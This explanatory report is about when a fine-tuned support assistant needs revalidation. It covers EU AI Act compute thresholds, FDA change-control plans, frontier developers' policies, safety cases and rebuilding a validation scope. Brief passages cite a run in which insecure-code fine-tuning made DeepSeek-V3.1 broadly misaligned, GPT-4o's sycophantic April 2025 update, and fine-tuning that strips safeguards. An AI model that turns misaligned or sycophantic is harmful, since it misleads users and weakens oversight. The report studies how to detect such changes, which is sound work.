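The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies another developer's model also becomes a provider. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models. As an indicative threshold, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

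Many developers don't publish their training compute. If the modifier can neither find nor estimate the figure, a fixed threshold applies. It is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model. Most models in each class took more compute to train than the 10²⁵ or 10²³ FLOP assumed here, so a modifier who doesn't know the true figure usually faces a lower threshold than one who does.

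Crossing the threshold mostly adds documentation duties. The new provider has to document the modification, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the new training data. The documentation duty sets no minimum test score, so a provider could report a 20-point loss and still meet it. The new provider also has to evaluate the modified model for systemic risks and reduce them, but only if the original model has systemic risk.

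The one-third criterion doesn't apply to the original developer. Under the guidelines, everything that developer does to a model after the main pretraining run is part of the same model's lifecycle, so an update like OpenAI's change to GPT-4o in April 2025 doesn't create a new model. The developer must keep the model's documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, assess that risk continuously, with more thorough checks before key decisions. The developer's own fine-tuning also counts towards the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out, so further training can bring a model under the stricter rules.

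When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it is less obvious who has modified it. The European Commission decides this case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

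### Misalignment at a millionth of the threshold

To see how much fine-tuning the criterion would catch, one can use the approximation that the guidelines give for large language models:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

*C* is the compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, counted again on each pass through the data. In one of the guidelines' worked examples, 164 passes through 61 billion tokens count as about 10 trillion tokens.

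At 500 tokens per record, the company's twenty passes total 512 million tokens. We assume that its 8-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares this run with the experiment in which 5,400 examples of insecure code made DeepSeek-V3.1 broadly misaligned. That model uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so *P* is 37 billion. For DeepSeek-V3.1, we assume 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 1,000 tokens per example, which is probably an overestimate.

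| | Support assistant | DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning tokens | 512 million | 5.4 million |
| Fine-tuning compute | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Original training compute | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| One third of the original | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Fine-tuning as a share of that third | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

The DeepSeek run used about a millionth of the compute that would have made its developer a provider. Misalignment set in after the first fifth of the examples, at about one five-millionth of that compute. These figures are slightly too high because the run used LoRA, which doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights and so needs roughly four operations per parameter and token instead of six. Even if every example had 10,000 tokens, the run would reach only a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.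 The actual run used about 1/28,000 of the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²² operations.

Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so that number cancels out and the comparison depends only on whether the new training uses more than a third as many tokens as the original training. For the support company, that threshold is 5 trillion tokens, or about 195,000 passes through its logs.

Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the formula includes neither the content of the data nor the learning rate. Two runs of the same length get the same figure even if one trains on secure code and the other on insecure code, or if one uses a higher learning rate, so no compute threshold can separate the harmful runs from the harmless ones.

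*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) raises a similar objection to compute thresholds, which can miss a small amount of fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. A developer could also stop just below the threshold or restructure the training to need less compute. A threshold based on the amount of fine-tuning data has much the same weaknesses.

### Why a regulator might still choose compute

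The criterion is easy to check because a company needs only the number of parameters and the number of training tokens before and after fine-tuning. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. For the support company, even an error of 1,000% would not change the result.

A company can also work out before it starts training whether the rule will give it legal duties. It needs to know by then whether to record its data sources and budget for documentation. If the trigger were a measured change in behaviour, the company would find out only after training and testing the model.

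The obvious alternative is to judge a modified model by how much its behaviour has changed. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to measure this. A tester can compare the two models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions, which is much like counting item flips. The other way is to use proxies that are easier to measure, such as the amount of compute or data, once experiments have shown how well they predict the change in behaviour. The researchers set no threshold because they think policymakers and lawyers should decide it, and they say there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one.

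The result of a behavioural test would also depend on the prompt, the grader and the benchmark, so two honest companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. They would be much less likely to disagree about how much compute was used.

The one-third criterion determines who must give documents to regulators and to companies that build on the model, and isn't meant to detect every harmful change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. If the Commission lowered the threshold a millionfold to include the insecure-code run, almost everyone who fine-tunes a model and puts it on the market would become a provider, and the AI Office would have to supervise them all. The guidelines describe the criterion as mainly forward-looking, since few modifications meet it today.

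These are good reasons for using compute to assign legal duties, but being below the threshold is no reason for the support company to trust its old test results.

### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act has a different rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. This rule covers the whole system and its use, and has no compute threshold. Before selling such a system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

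CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains when a change to an already assessed system requires a new conformity assessment. A change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. If someone other than the original provider made the change, they become the provider.

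CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then starts using it to judge employees for promotion as well, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds analysis of video recordings. Together, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification. Regularly retraining the system on the latest twelve months of applications is a much less clear case, even though it might shift the system's accuracy for different groups. Lowering the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist is also an unclear case, and it changes no weights.

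In another example, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risks of surgery and another to raise alarms on the ward. The alarm system sets its thresholds partly from the first system's risk scores. The first system's provider retrains it on data from newer patients under a plan declared in advance, so this probably isn't a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives a different range of scores from the range its provider tested it on, so it may be operating outside the conditions it was validated for, even though its weights haven't changed.

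CERRE cites the EU's Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules, under which a provider that needs a new assessment can keep old tests of aspects that the modification hasn't affected. This works well for a machine with a new motor and an unchanged door. It is harder to tell what fine-tuning has left unaffected, because the model uses the same weights for every task. The provider would usually need at least a short new test to justify relying on an old one.

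If a system keeps learning in use, its provider can avoid reassessment for changes that it determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment, because these don't count as substantial. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered whether providers of general-purpose models could meet this condition by calculating how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change behaviour. They knew of no technique for doing so and doubted that one would appear soon. A provider can plan to retrain every year and specify the data and tests in advance, but it can't yet calculate what the retraining will do.

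In 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. A system already in service by then generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A large enough retraining could therefore bring an older system under the Act for the first time. In June 2026, CERRE reported that the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification, so providers had little official help in deciding how much retraining would be enough.

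Answering customers' software questions isn't normally a high-risk use, so the support company doesn't need a conformity assessment for its assistant. Retraining the assistant on logs changes every weight but doesn't make it a high-risk system. If the personnel department wrote a prompt that made the same assistant rank job applicants, however, the company would become the provider of a high-risk system, even with the weights unchanged.

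The company should still write down what the assistant is for. According to Mayer Brown, draft guidance that the Commission published in May 2026 treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude the high-risk uses.

### Agreeing on changes in advance: US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get permission for future changes when they first submit a device, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), first finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, covers these plans for devices that use AI. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

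A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol states how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and compares the modified device with the unmodified one.

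Suppose a manufacturer sells software that marks suspicious areas on chest scans for a radiologist to check. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still detects at least 90% of tumours and raises no more false alarms than before. If a retrained version detects 92% and doesn't raise more false alarms, the manufacturer can release it. If it detects 88%, the manufacturer has to record the failure and keep the old version in use.

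A plan can't cover a change in the device's intended use, so a manufacturer that wanted its software to diagnose patients without a radiologist would need a new submission. The FDA's ordinary rules apply if a change isn't in the plan or if the manufacturer doesn't follow the method in the protocol. Under those rules, a significant change generally needs a new submission, while a minor one may need only internal records.

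This approach requires the manufacturer to commit to a test and accept the result. The manufacturer doesn't have to predict what retraining will do, so it avoids the difficulty that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe. The comparison with the unmodified device also guards against small losses adding up over many updates.

A plan of this kind would be hard to write for a general-purpose assistant. The scan software has one task and a few measures that matter, whereas retraining the support assistant might damage its refusals, its Turkish or its answers about billing. The acceptance criteria cover only the abilities that someone thought to list. The support company could still adopt the same three documents voluntarily, so that it sets its margins before seeing any results.

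### Banks

For fifteen years, US banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7, which advised them to validate a model again after any material change. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports. It therefore applies when a large bank retrains a conventional credit-scoring model, but not when the bank fine-tunes a chat assistant. Even where it applies, supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the agencies plan to ask for information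 on AI models, including generative ones, so the gap may be temporary.

### Frontier developers' own rules

The companies that build the most capable models have also written their own rules for when to test again. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment once a model had become notably more capable than the last one assessed. One sign was a fourfold rise in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as raw computation. Another was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, counted in calendar time because Anthropic had no good way to measure how much they add.

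In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models again after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their policies, so these figures illustrate the approach but may not be the current rules.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses no such figures. It covers incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large rise in capability. It also covers changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies as a result. This second condition is close to a test of whether a model has left its validated regime, but it concerns only severe risks, such as help with biological weapons.

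All three policies focus mainly on dangerous new abilities. A model that became worse at its intended task, or sycophantic as GPT-4o did in April 2025, wouldn't trigger them unless it also became more capable.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law sets no numerical test for "substantially modified". It requires the largest developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide which changes qualify, so two of them could treat similar updates differently.

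The support company is far too small for any of these rules to apply, but it can write its own. The simplest would be to rerun the core tests after any change to the weights, however small. A regulator needs a proxy for changes in behaviour because it has to cover thousands of companies, but a company with one model can measure those changes directly. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if each of the 2,000 support questions and its answer came to 1,000 tokens, the whole test would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute for the training run.

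## Writing the new validation scope

The company now has to state what people may rely on the fine-tuned assistant to do. Its candidate is the version it retrained with gentler settings, which scored 78% on support questions and fell outside the 3-point margin. That result doesn't show whether the old claims about refusals, the probe or logs still hold, so the company has to decide on each claim in the old scope separately.

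### Sorting the old claims

The claim "validated for customer support" is too vague to re-test. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a test result by five fields. For the company's 80% result, these are the object tested (the reference model's weights), the population of cases (customers' support questions), the conditions (the usual prompt and settings), the outcome (the share of answers graded right) and the period (the months the questions came from). Fine-tuning changes the object in every claim, and a result doesn't carry over to a later build just because the product has kept its name.

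Once the company has written each claim this way, it can choose one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Kept after a short check | A reason why the change could not have affected the claim, and a quick test that would expose a mistake in that reason |
| Re-tested in full | New results that meet a margin or limit set before testing |
| Narrowed | The same, for a smaller range of inputs or uses, on questions that played no part in choosing the range |
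| Withdrawn | A failed test, or no adequate test |

Few claims qualify for a short check. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights, so one measurement is enough to confirm that the model still fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. If the company had used LoRA and switched the adapter off for customers, it could compare the weights in use with the reference file. Published evidence about the training method isn't a strong enough reason to use a short check.

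Narrowing the claim is risky when the company chooses the range after seeing the results. Suppose the 2,000 support questions cover 20 topics of 100 questions each, and the new model is really 2 points worse on every topic. About six topics will still show no loss by chance. If the company narrowed its claim to those topics, the results would seem to support a false claim. The company therefore has to confirm the narrowed claim on new questions.

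Reynolds classifies each claim as supported, defeated or unresolved. The company should record whether it withdrew a claim because the model failed a test or because nobody ran one. An unresolved claim may need only a test, while a defeated one needs a different model or a narrower use.

### Why an untested claim can't stay

The evidence for an existing claim came from the model's weights before fine-tuning, so keeping the claim until someone shows that it is false assumes that fine-tuning did no damage.

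*Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) measures how much error that assumption can introduce. Its system keeps a record of how well various models write code. When a developer updates a model, the system carries forward the old version's successes without testing them again. Over five updates and a set of 820 problems, this cut the output tokens needed for testing by 77% to 89% but overstated the new versions' scores by 1.70 to 4.51 points. The order of the models barely changed, so the shortcut may be good enough for choosing between them, but it isn't good enough for checking a 3-point margin, because the overstatement can be larger than the margin.

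The shortcut can only overstate a score, because it misses answers that were right and have become wrong. If the support company re-tested only the 400 questions that the reference model got wrong, it would find 90 newly right answers and report 1,690 out of 2,000, or 84.5%. The real score is 78%, because 130 previously right answers are now wrong.

A claim that combines several results needs its own test. Suppose the assistant complies with 2% of harmful requests and the probe misses half of all harmful requests. The share that gets past both is 1% if the two failures are independent, but 2% if the probe misses every request that the assistant complies with. Reynolds shows that multiplying the two rates can give the wrong figure even when both are accurate and come from the same cases. The company should therefore run harmful requests through the whole system and count how many get past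 both safeguards.

### How safety cases handle updates

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has a main claim, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for each. When the system changes, its owner has to find out which evidence no longer holds.

In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022), Cheng, Doan and colleagues partly automated this for a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when its vision system detects an obstacle. They labelled each piece of evidence with the things it depends on and, where possible, wrote it as a formula. For example, braking for an obstacle that isn't there is safe only if whatever is behind the vehicle keeps a long enough braking distance. If the factory brings in faster vehicles, engineers can search for "braking distance" to find this assumption and use the formula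 to check whether it still holds.

The search can have three results. All the evidence may still hold, in which case the engineers only update the numbers. Some evidence may fail but become valid again after more data or testing. The argument may also no longer fit the system, in which case people have to rewrite it. Even when all the evidence seems to hold, the researchers suggest repeating some tests, because the argument itself may have gaps.

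This search saves less work for a fine-tuned language model, because nearly all evidence about the model's behaviour depends on its weights, so the search would return almost the whole safety case. It is more useful when the company changes something that affects only a few claims, such as the engineers' prompt.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a safety case pattern for AI systems that change often. The pattern's main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Four things support the claim: a controlled process for updating and rolling back, a comparison with the previous version, safety indicators that stay within limits set in advance, and a record of who approved the update. All evidence carries a date and a version.

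The pattern's comparison requires only that there be no statistically significant degradation. Lee and colleagues use a non-inferiority margin in a different pattern. The company should use one here too, comparing the new version with both the original model and the previous version.

Not every claim needs manual review. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes automatic re-checks for low-stakes claims and manual review for high-stakes ones. Monitoring results from after release are harder to incorporate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) leaves to future work how such results should raise or lower confidence in a safety case.

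A safety case also covers only the dangers that someone thought to include. OpenAI could have kept an up-to-date safety case for GPT-4o in April 2025 and still released the sycophantic version if none of the safety case's claims concerned sycophancy.

### Claims for logs and for inputs in between

The old scope doesn't cover logs, so the company has to add a claim about them. The evidence must come from faults that the model didn't see in training, and the simplest source is records from the month after the training data end. Suppose the model diagnoses 330 of 500 such records correctly. The company can then claim 66% accuracy, give or take about 4 points, on the kinds of faults that occurred that month.

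Many inputs will mix the two domains, as when a customer asks an ordinary question and pastes in part of a log. Good results on plain questions and on bare logs don't show how the model will handle both together. The model might take the pasted lines as a sign that an engineer is asking, and reply in shorthand that the customer can't follow.

The company can build a test for this by adding log lines to 300 support questions that it hasn't used for training or for choosing a checkpoint. Both models answer all of them, with these hypothetical results:

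| Log lines added | Questions | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 78% | 76% |
| 10 | 100 | 73% | 62% |
| 100 | 100 | 65% | 45% |
| All | 300 | 72% | 61% |

The breakdown is more informative than the average because it shows that the gap grows from 2 points to 20 as the logs get longer. It is also the company's first evidence of how the reference model performs on logs. Each group has only 100 questions, so the company would need a larger test before claiming that the new model is safe to use with a single log line.

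### Estimating accuracy without labels

Grading these answers takes people's time, but estimating accuracy from unlabelled traffic instead requires an assumption about how the right answers relate to the new inputs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can make this estimate for every kind of shift, even with complete knowledge of the old questions and their answers and access to every new input. The right answer can change while the text stays the same, as in the earlier "connection refused" example.

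If the right answers stay the same and only the mix of inputs changes, as is usually assumed, the company can reweight its old test results. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this method. Suppose the new model gets 1,500 of 1,900 English questions right (79%) and 60 of 100 Turkish ones (60%). If half of all customers start writing in Turkish, the estimated accuracy is halfway between the two, or 69.5%. But the method can't estimate accuracy on logs, because the old test contains none.

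Garg and colleagues' method estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. If the model is 78% accurate on the test set, one finds the confidence level that 78% of its test answers exceed, perhaps 0.62. If only 70% of its answers to new inputs exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy on those inputs is 70%. In tests on image and text classifiers, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But fine-tuning can change how confidence relates to accuracy, so the company would have to find the level again for the new model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that estimates based only on the model under test become less reliable as inputs shift, and adds a second model to help with the estimate.

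Another way to estimate accuracy is to train several copies of a model and measure how often they agree on the new inputs. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this on copies fine-tuned from one base model. The method was reliable only when each copy started with a different random output layer. Copies that differed only in the order or choice of training examples agreed too often on unfamiliar inputs, so the method overestimated accuracy. The support assistant keeps its pretrained output layer, so a few extra runs with shuffled data would probably overestimate its accuracy too.

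The suitability filter (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) is the closest method to what the company needs. It uses confidence and similar signals to estimate how likely each answer is to be right, then runs a non-inferiority test on those estimates. The result is either "suitable" or "inconclusive". The researchers ran nearly 29,000 experiments on classifying land use in satellite images. In about 8,400 of them, accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points, and the result was never "suitable". When the drop was smaller, the result was sometimes "suitable".

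The filter has only been built for classifiers, and it assumes that right answers don't change. Because it measures average accuracy, it can't protect against rare but serious failures. Its guarantee also requires accurate estimates on the new inputs, which only labels can confirm. Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small sample and adjusting the margin. Suppose the filter estimates accuracy correctly on the old test but estimates 77% on new traffic, where the model's accuracy on 200 labelled examples is 70%. The estimate is 7 points too high, so a 3-point margin becomes −4. The model would then pass only if its estimated accuracy on new traffic were clearly at least 4 points higher than on the old test. But with 200 labels, the 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, as large as the original margin.

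*Operadic consistency* (2026) predicted the accuracy of twelve language models on four sets of questions from the consistency of each model's answers. Each prediction also required the other eleven models' true scores on the same questions. The predictions were off by 3.0 points on average and by 13.1 at worst. The average error is as large as the company's margin, so the predictions aren't accurate enough to determine whether a model meets it.

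Such estimates are more useful for deciding what to label first. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to rank US cities and product categories by how well a text classifier would do on each. Asking a language model to predict the classifier's mistakes gave more reliable rankings than measuring how much the text had changed. The rankings were best when accuracy varied widely and the predicted mistakes resembled the real ones. The company could have another model predict the assistant's mistakes across languages, products and log formats, then have people label the groups with the highest predicted error rates first.

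### Spending a limited budget

Running the tests takes little compute compared with training, so the main limit is usually the time people have to read answers. At two minutes per answer, 100 hours covers 3,000 answers. The company should spend those hours first on the claims whose failure would do the most harm, such as those about refusals, and then on the claims most likely to have failed. If a single test could rule out the checkpoint, it makes sense to finish that test before anyone reads 2,000 support answers.

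While training is still running, a small set of tests is enough to compare checkpoints. Joshi and colleagues tried all 84 possible sets of three from their nine measures of earlier ability. On the chemistry task, 23 of these sets led to the same choice of settings as the full nine. Twelve of the 23 also did so on both other tasks, and the worst of the 23 lowered the combined score by less than 1.4 points. A few tests can stand in for all nine because most of the abilities rise and fall together. The company could run every test during one set of trial runs, see which few tests lead to the same choices as the full set, and use only those in later runs.

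However, small question sets can't support the final claims. On 200 questions, even a model with no measured loss would fail the 3-point margin, so the chosen checkpoint needs the full test.

A company with many monitors also has to decide which to re-test first. Duan trained a program to predict which probes an update would damage from the type of update, the probe's purpose and layer, its earlier accuracy and the reference model's activations. Re-testing the 30% of probes with the highest predicted risk found as much as 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler ways of choosing.

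The program was less impressive on a model it hadn't learned from. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the actual losses, against 0.64 for a table of past averages, and this improvement fell short of Duan's target. The study covered only two models, so any other company's model would also be new to the program. A simple rule based on Duan's results, such as checking privacy probes first and harmfulness probes next, may work nearly as well. Duan describes the predictions as "triage, not certification", so a low predicted risk can delay a re-test but not replace it. The support company has only one probe and should just test it.

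### The company's decision

Suppose the remaining tests are complete. The unchanged probe's AUC has fallen from 0.95 to 0.87. The company has retrained the probe on the stored labelled requests and reset its threshold. The retrained probe's AUC is 0.94 for requests in plain language but only 0.74 for requests that contain logs. In the table, "new model" means the fine-tuned checkpoint.

| Old claim | New evidence | Decision | Revised wording |
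|---|---|---|---|
| Fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card | Same number of weights; memory use measured once | Kept after a short check | "Each model fits on one 24-gigabyte card." |
| Answers 80% of support questions correctly | 78%; the loss could be as large as 3.2 points, above the 3-point margin | Withdrawn for the new model (defeated) | "Reference model only: 80% on 2,000 support questions." |
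| Answers with confidence of at least 0.7 can go straight to customers | None for the new model | Withdrawn for the new model (unresolved) | "Reference model only." |
| Refuses harmful requests | No harmful answers to 400 requests, five tries each | Re-tested in full and passed | "New model: harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 133 requests like those tested." |
| Probe detects harmful requests with an AUC of 0.95 | Old probe stale; retrained probe reaches 0.94 on plain language and 0.74 with logs | Narrowed | "New model: retrained probe and new threshold, for plain language only." |
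| No claim about log diagnosis | 330 of 500 later records correct | Added | "New model: 66%, give or take 4 points, for engineers." |
| No claim about questions with pasted logs | Reference model 72%, new model 61% | Added for the reference model | "Reference model: 72%, give or take 5 points, with 1 to 100 log lines." |
| No claim about harmful answers to ordinary questions | None in 600 open-ended questions, half of them formatted like logs | Added | "New model: fewer than 1 in 200 on questions like those tested." |

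The new model therefore can't replace the old one for customers, which leaves the company four choices.

The company could return to an earlier checkpoint. In the example of choosing between three checkpoints, stopping at step 400 kept 79% on support questions but reached only 58% on logs. It would also have to repeat the tests with fresh support questions, because it has already used the old ones to reject a candidate.

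Retraining with replay might preserve more of the model's support ability while losing less of its performance on logs. It is the best choice if the company needs one model for everybody, but it takes the longest, and the company would have to repeat every test on the new model.

The company could limit the new model to engineers, or also offer it to customers with questions on a few topics where it does well. The second option would require testing the model on fresh questions about those topics, and a reliable way to recognise customers' questions about them.

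The last option is to send customers to the reference model, where the old results still apply, and engineers to the new one. This requires about 16 gigabytes of memory for a second model, and both versions have to be maintained.

For now, the company should separate the two groups this way, routing messages by account rather than by content, because a program that guessed whether a message came from an engineer would need its own validation. The routing still needs a test. If 3,000 test messages from customer accounts all reach the reference model, the error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The probe is also still weak on logs, so the company needs a separate text classifier, with its own test, to screen what engineers paste in. Without one, it has to decide whether the low rate of harmful answers in the refusal test is enough protection for a tool that only its own staff can use.

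### What reopens the scope

The scope should end with a list of the events that require revalidation and the claims each one affects. Any further training, however short, requires revalidating every claim about the changed model's behaviour. A new prompt, temperature, numerical precision or serving program requires revalidating the claims that depend on it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically testing a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model version, the prompts or the document collection changes. These tests check for new factual errors or weaker refusals and don't require identical wording.

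Claims need to be tested again when the model receives new types of input, even if its weights stay the same. The company's mixed test didn't cover customer messages with more than 100 log lines, so the company could track the share of such messages and run a new test if it passes 2%. A new language or product line should also prompt a new test.

The number of daily monitor alarms needs both an upper and a lower limit. A probe set to a 1% false-alarm rate should raise about 100 alarms for 10,000 harmless requests a day, and if only chance affected the number, it would stay between about 80 and 120 on most days. Real traffic varies more, so the company should set its limits from a few weeks of normal use. Several days below the lower limit matter as much as several days above the upper one, because the probe may have stopped detecting anything.

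When a system keeps learning from its users, there is no obvious point at which to re-test it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) suggests limiting how far such a model may drift from its tested state and stating how long each evaluation remains valid, though it says these ideas aren't fully developed. The support company's models change only when it retrains them, but its products and customers change all the time, so it is still sensible for each validation to expire after perhaps a year.

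If several customers or engineers report the same problem and no claim covers it, the company has to add a claim and test it. Until then, it should tell users that the scope doesn't cover that behaviour.
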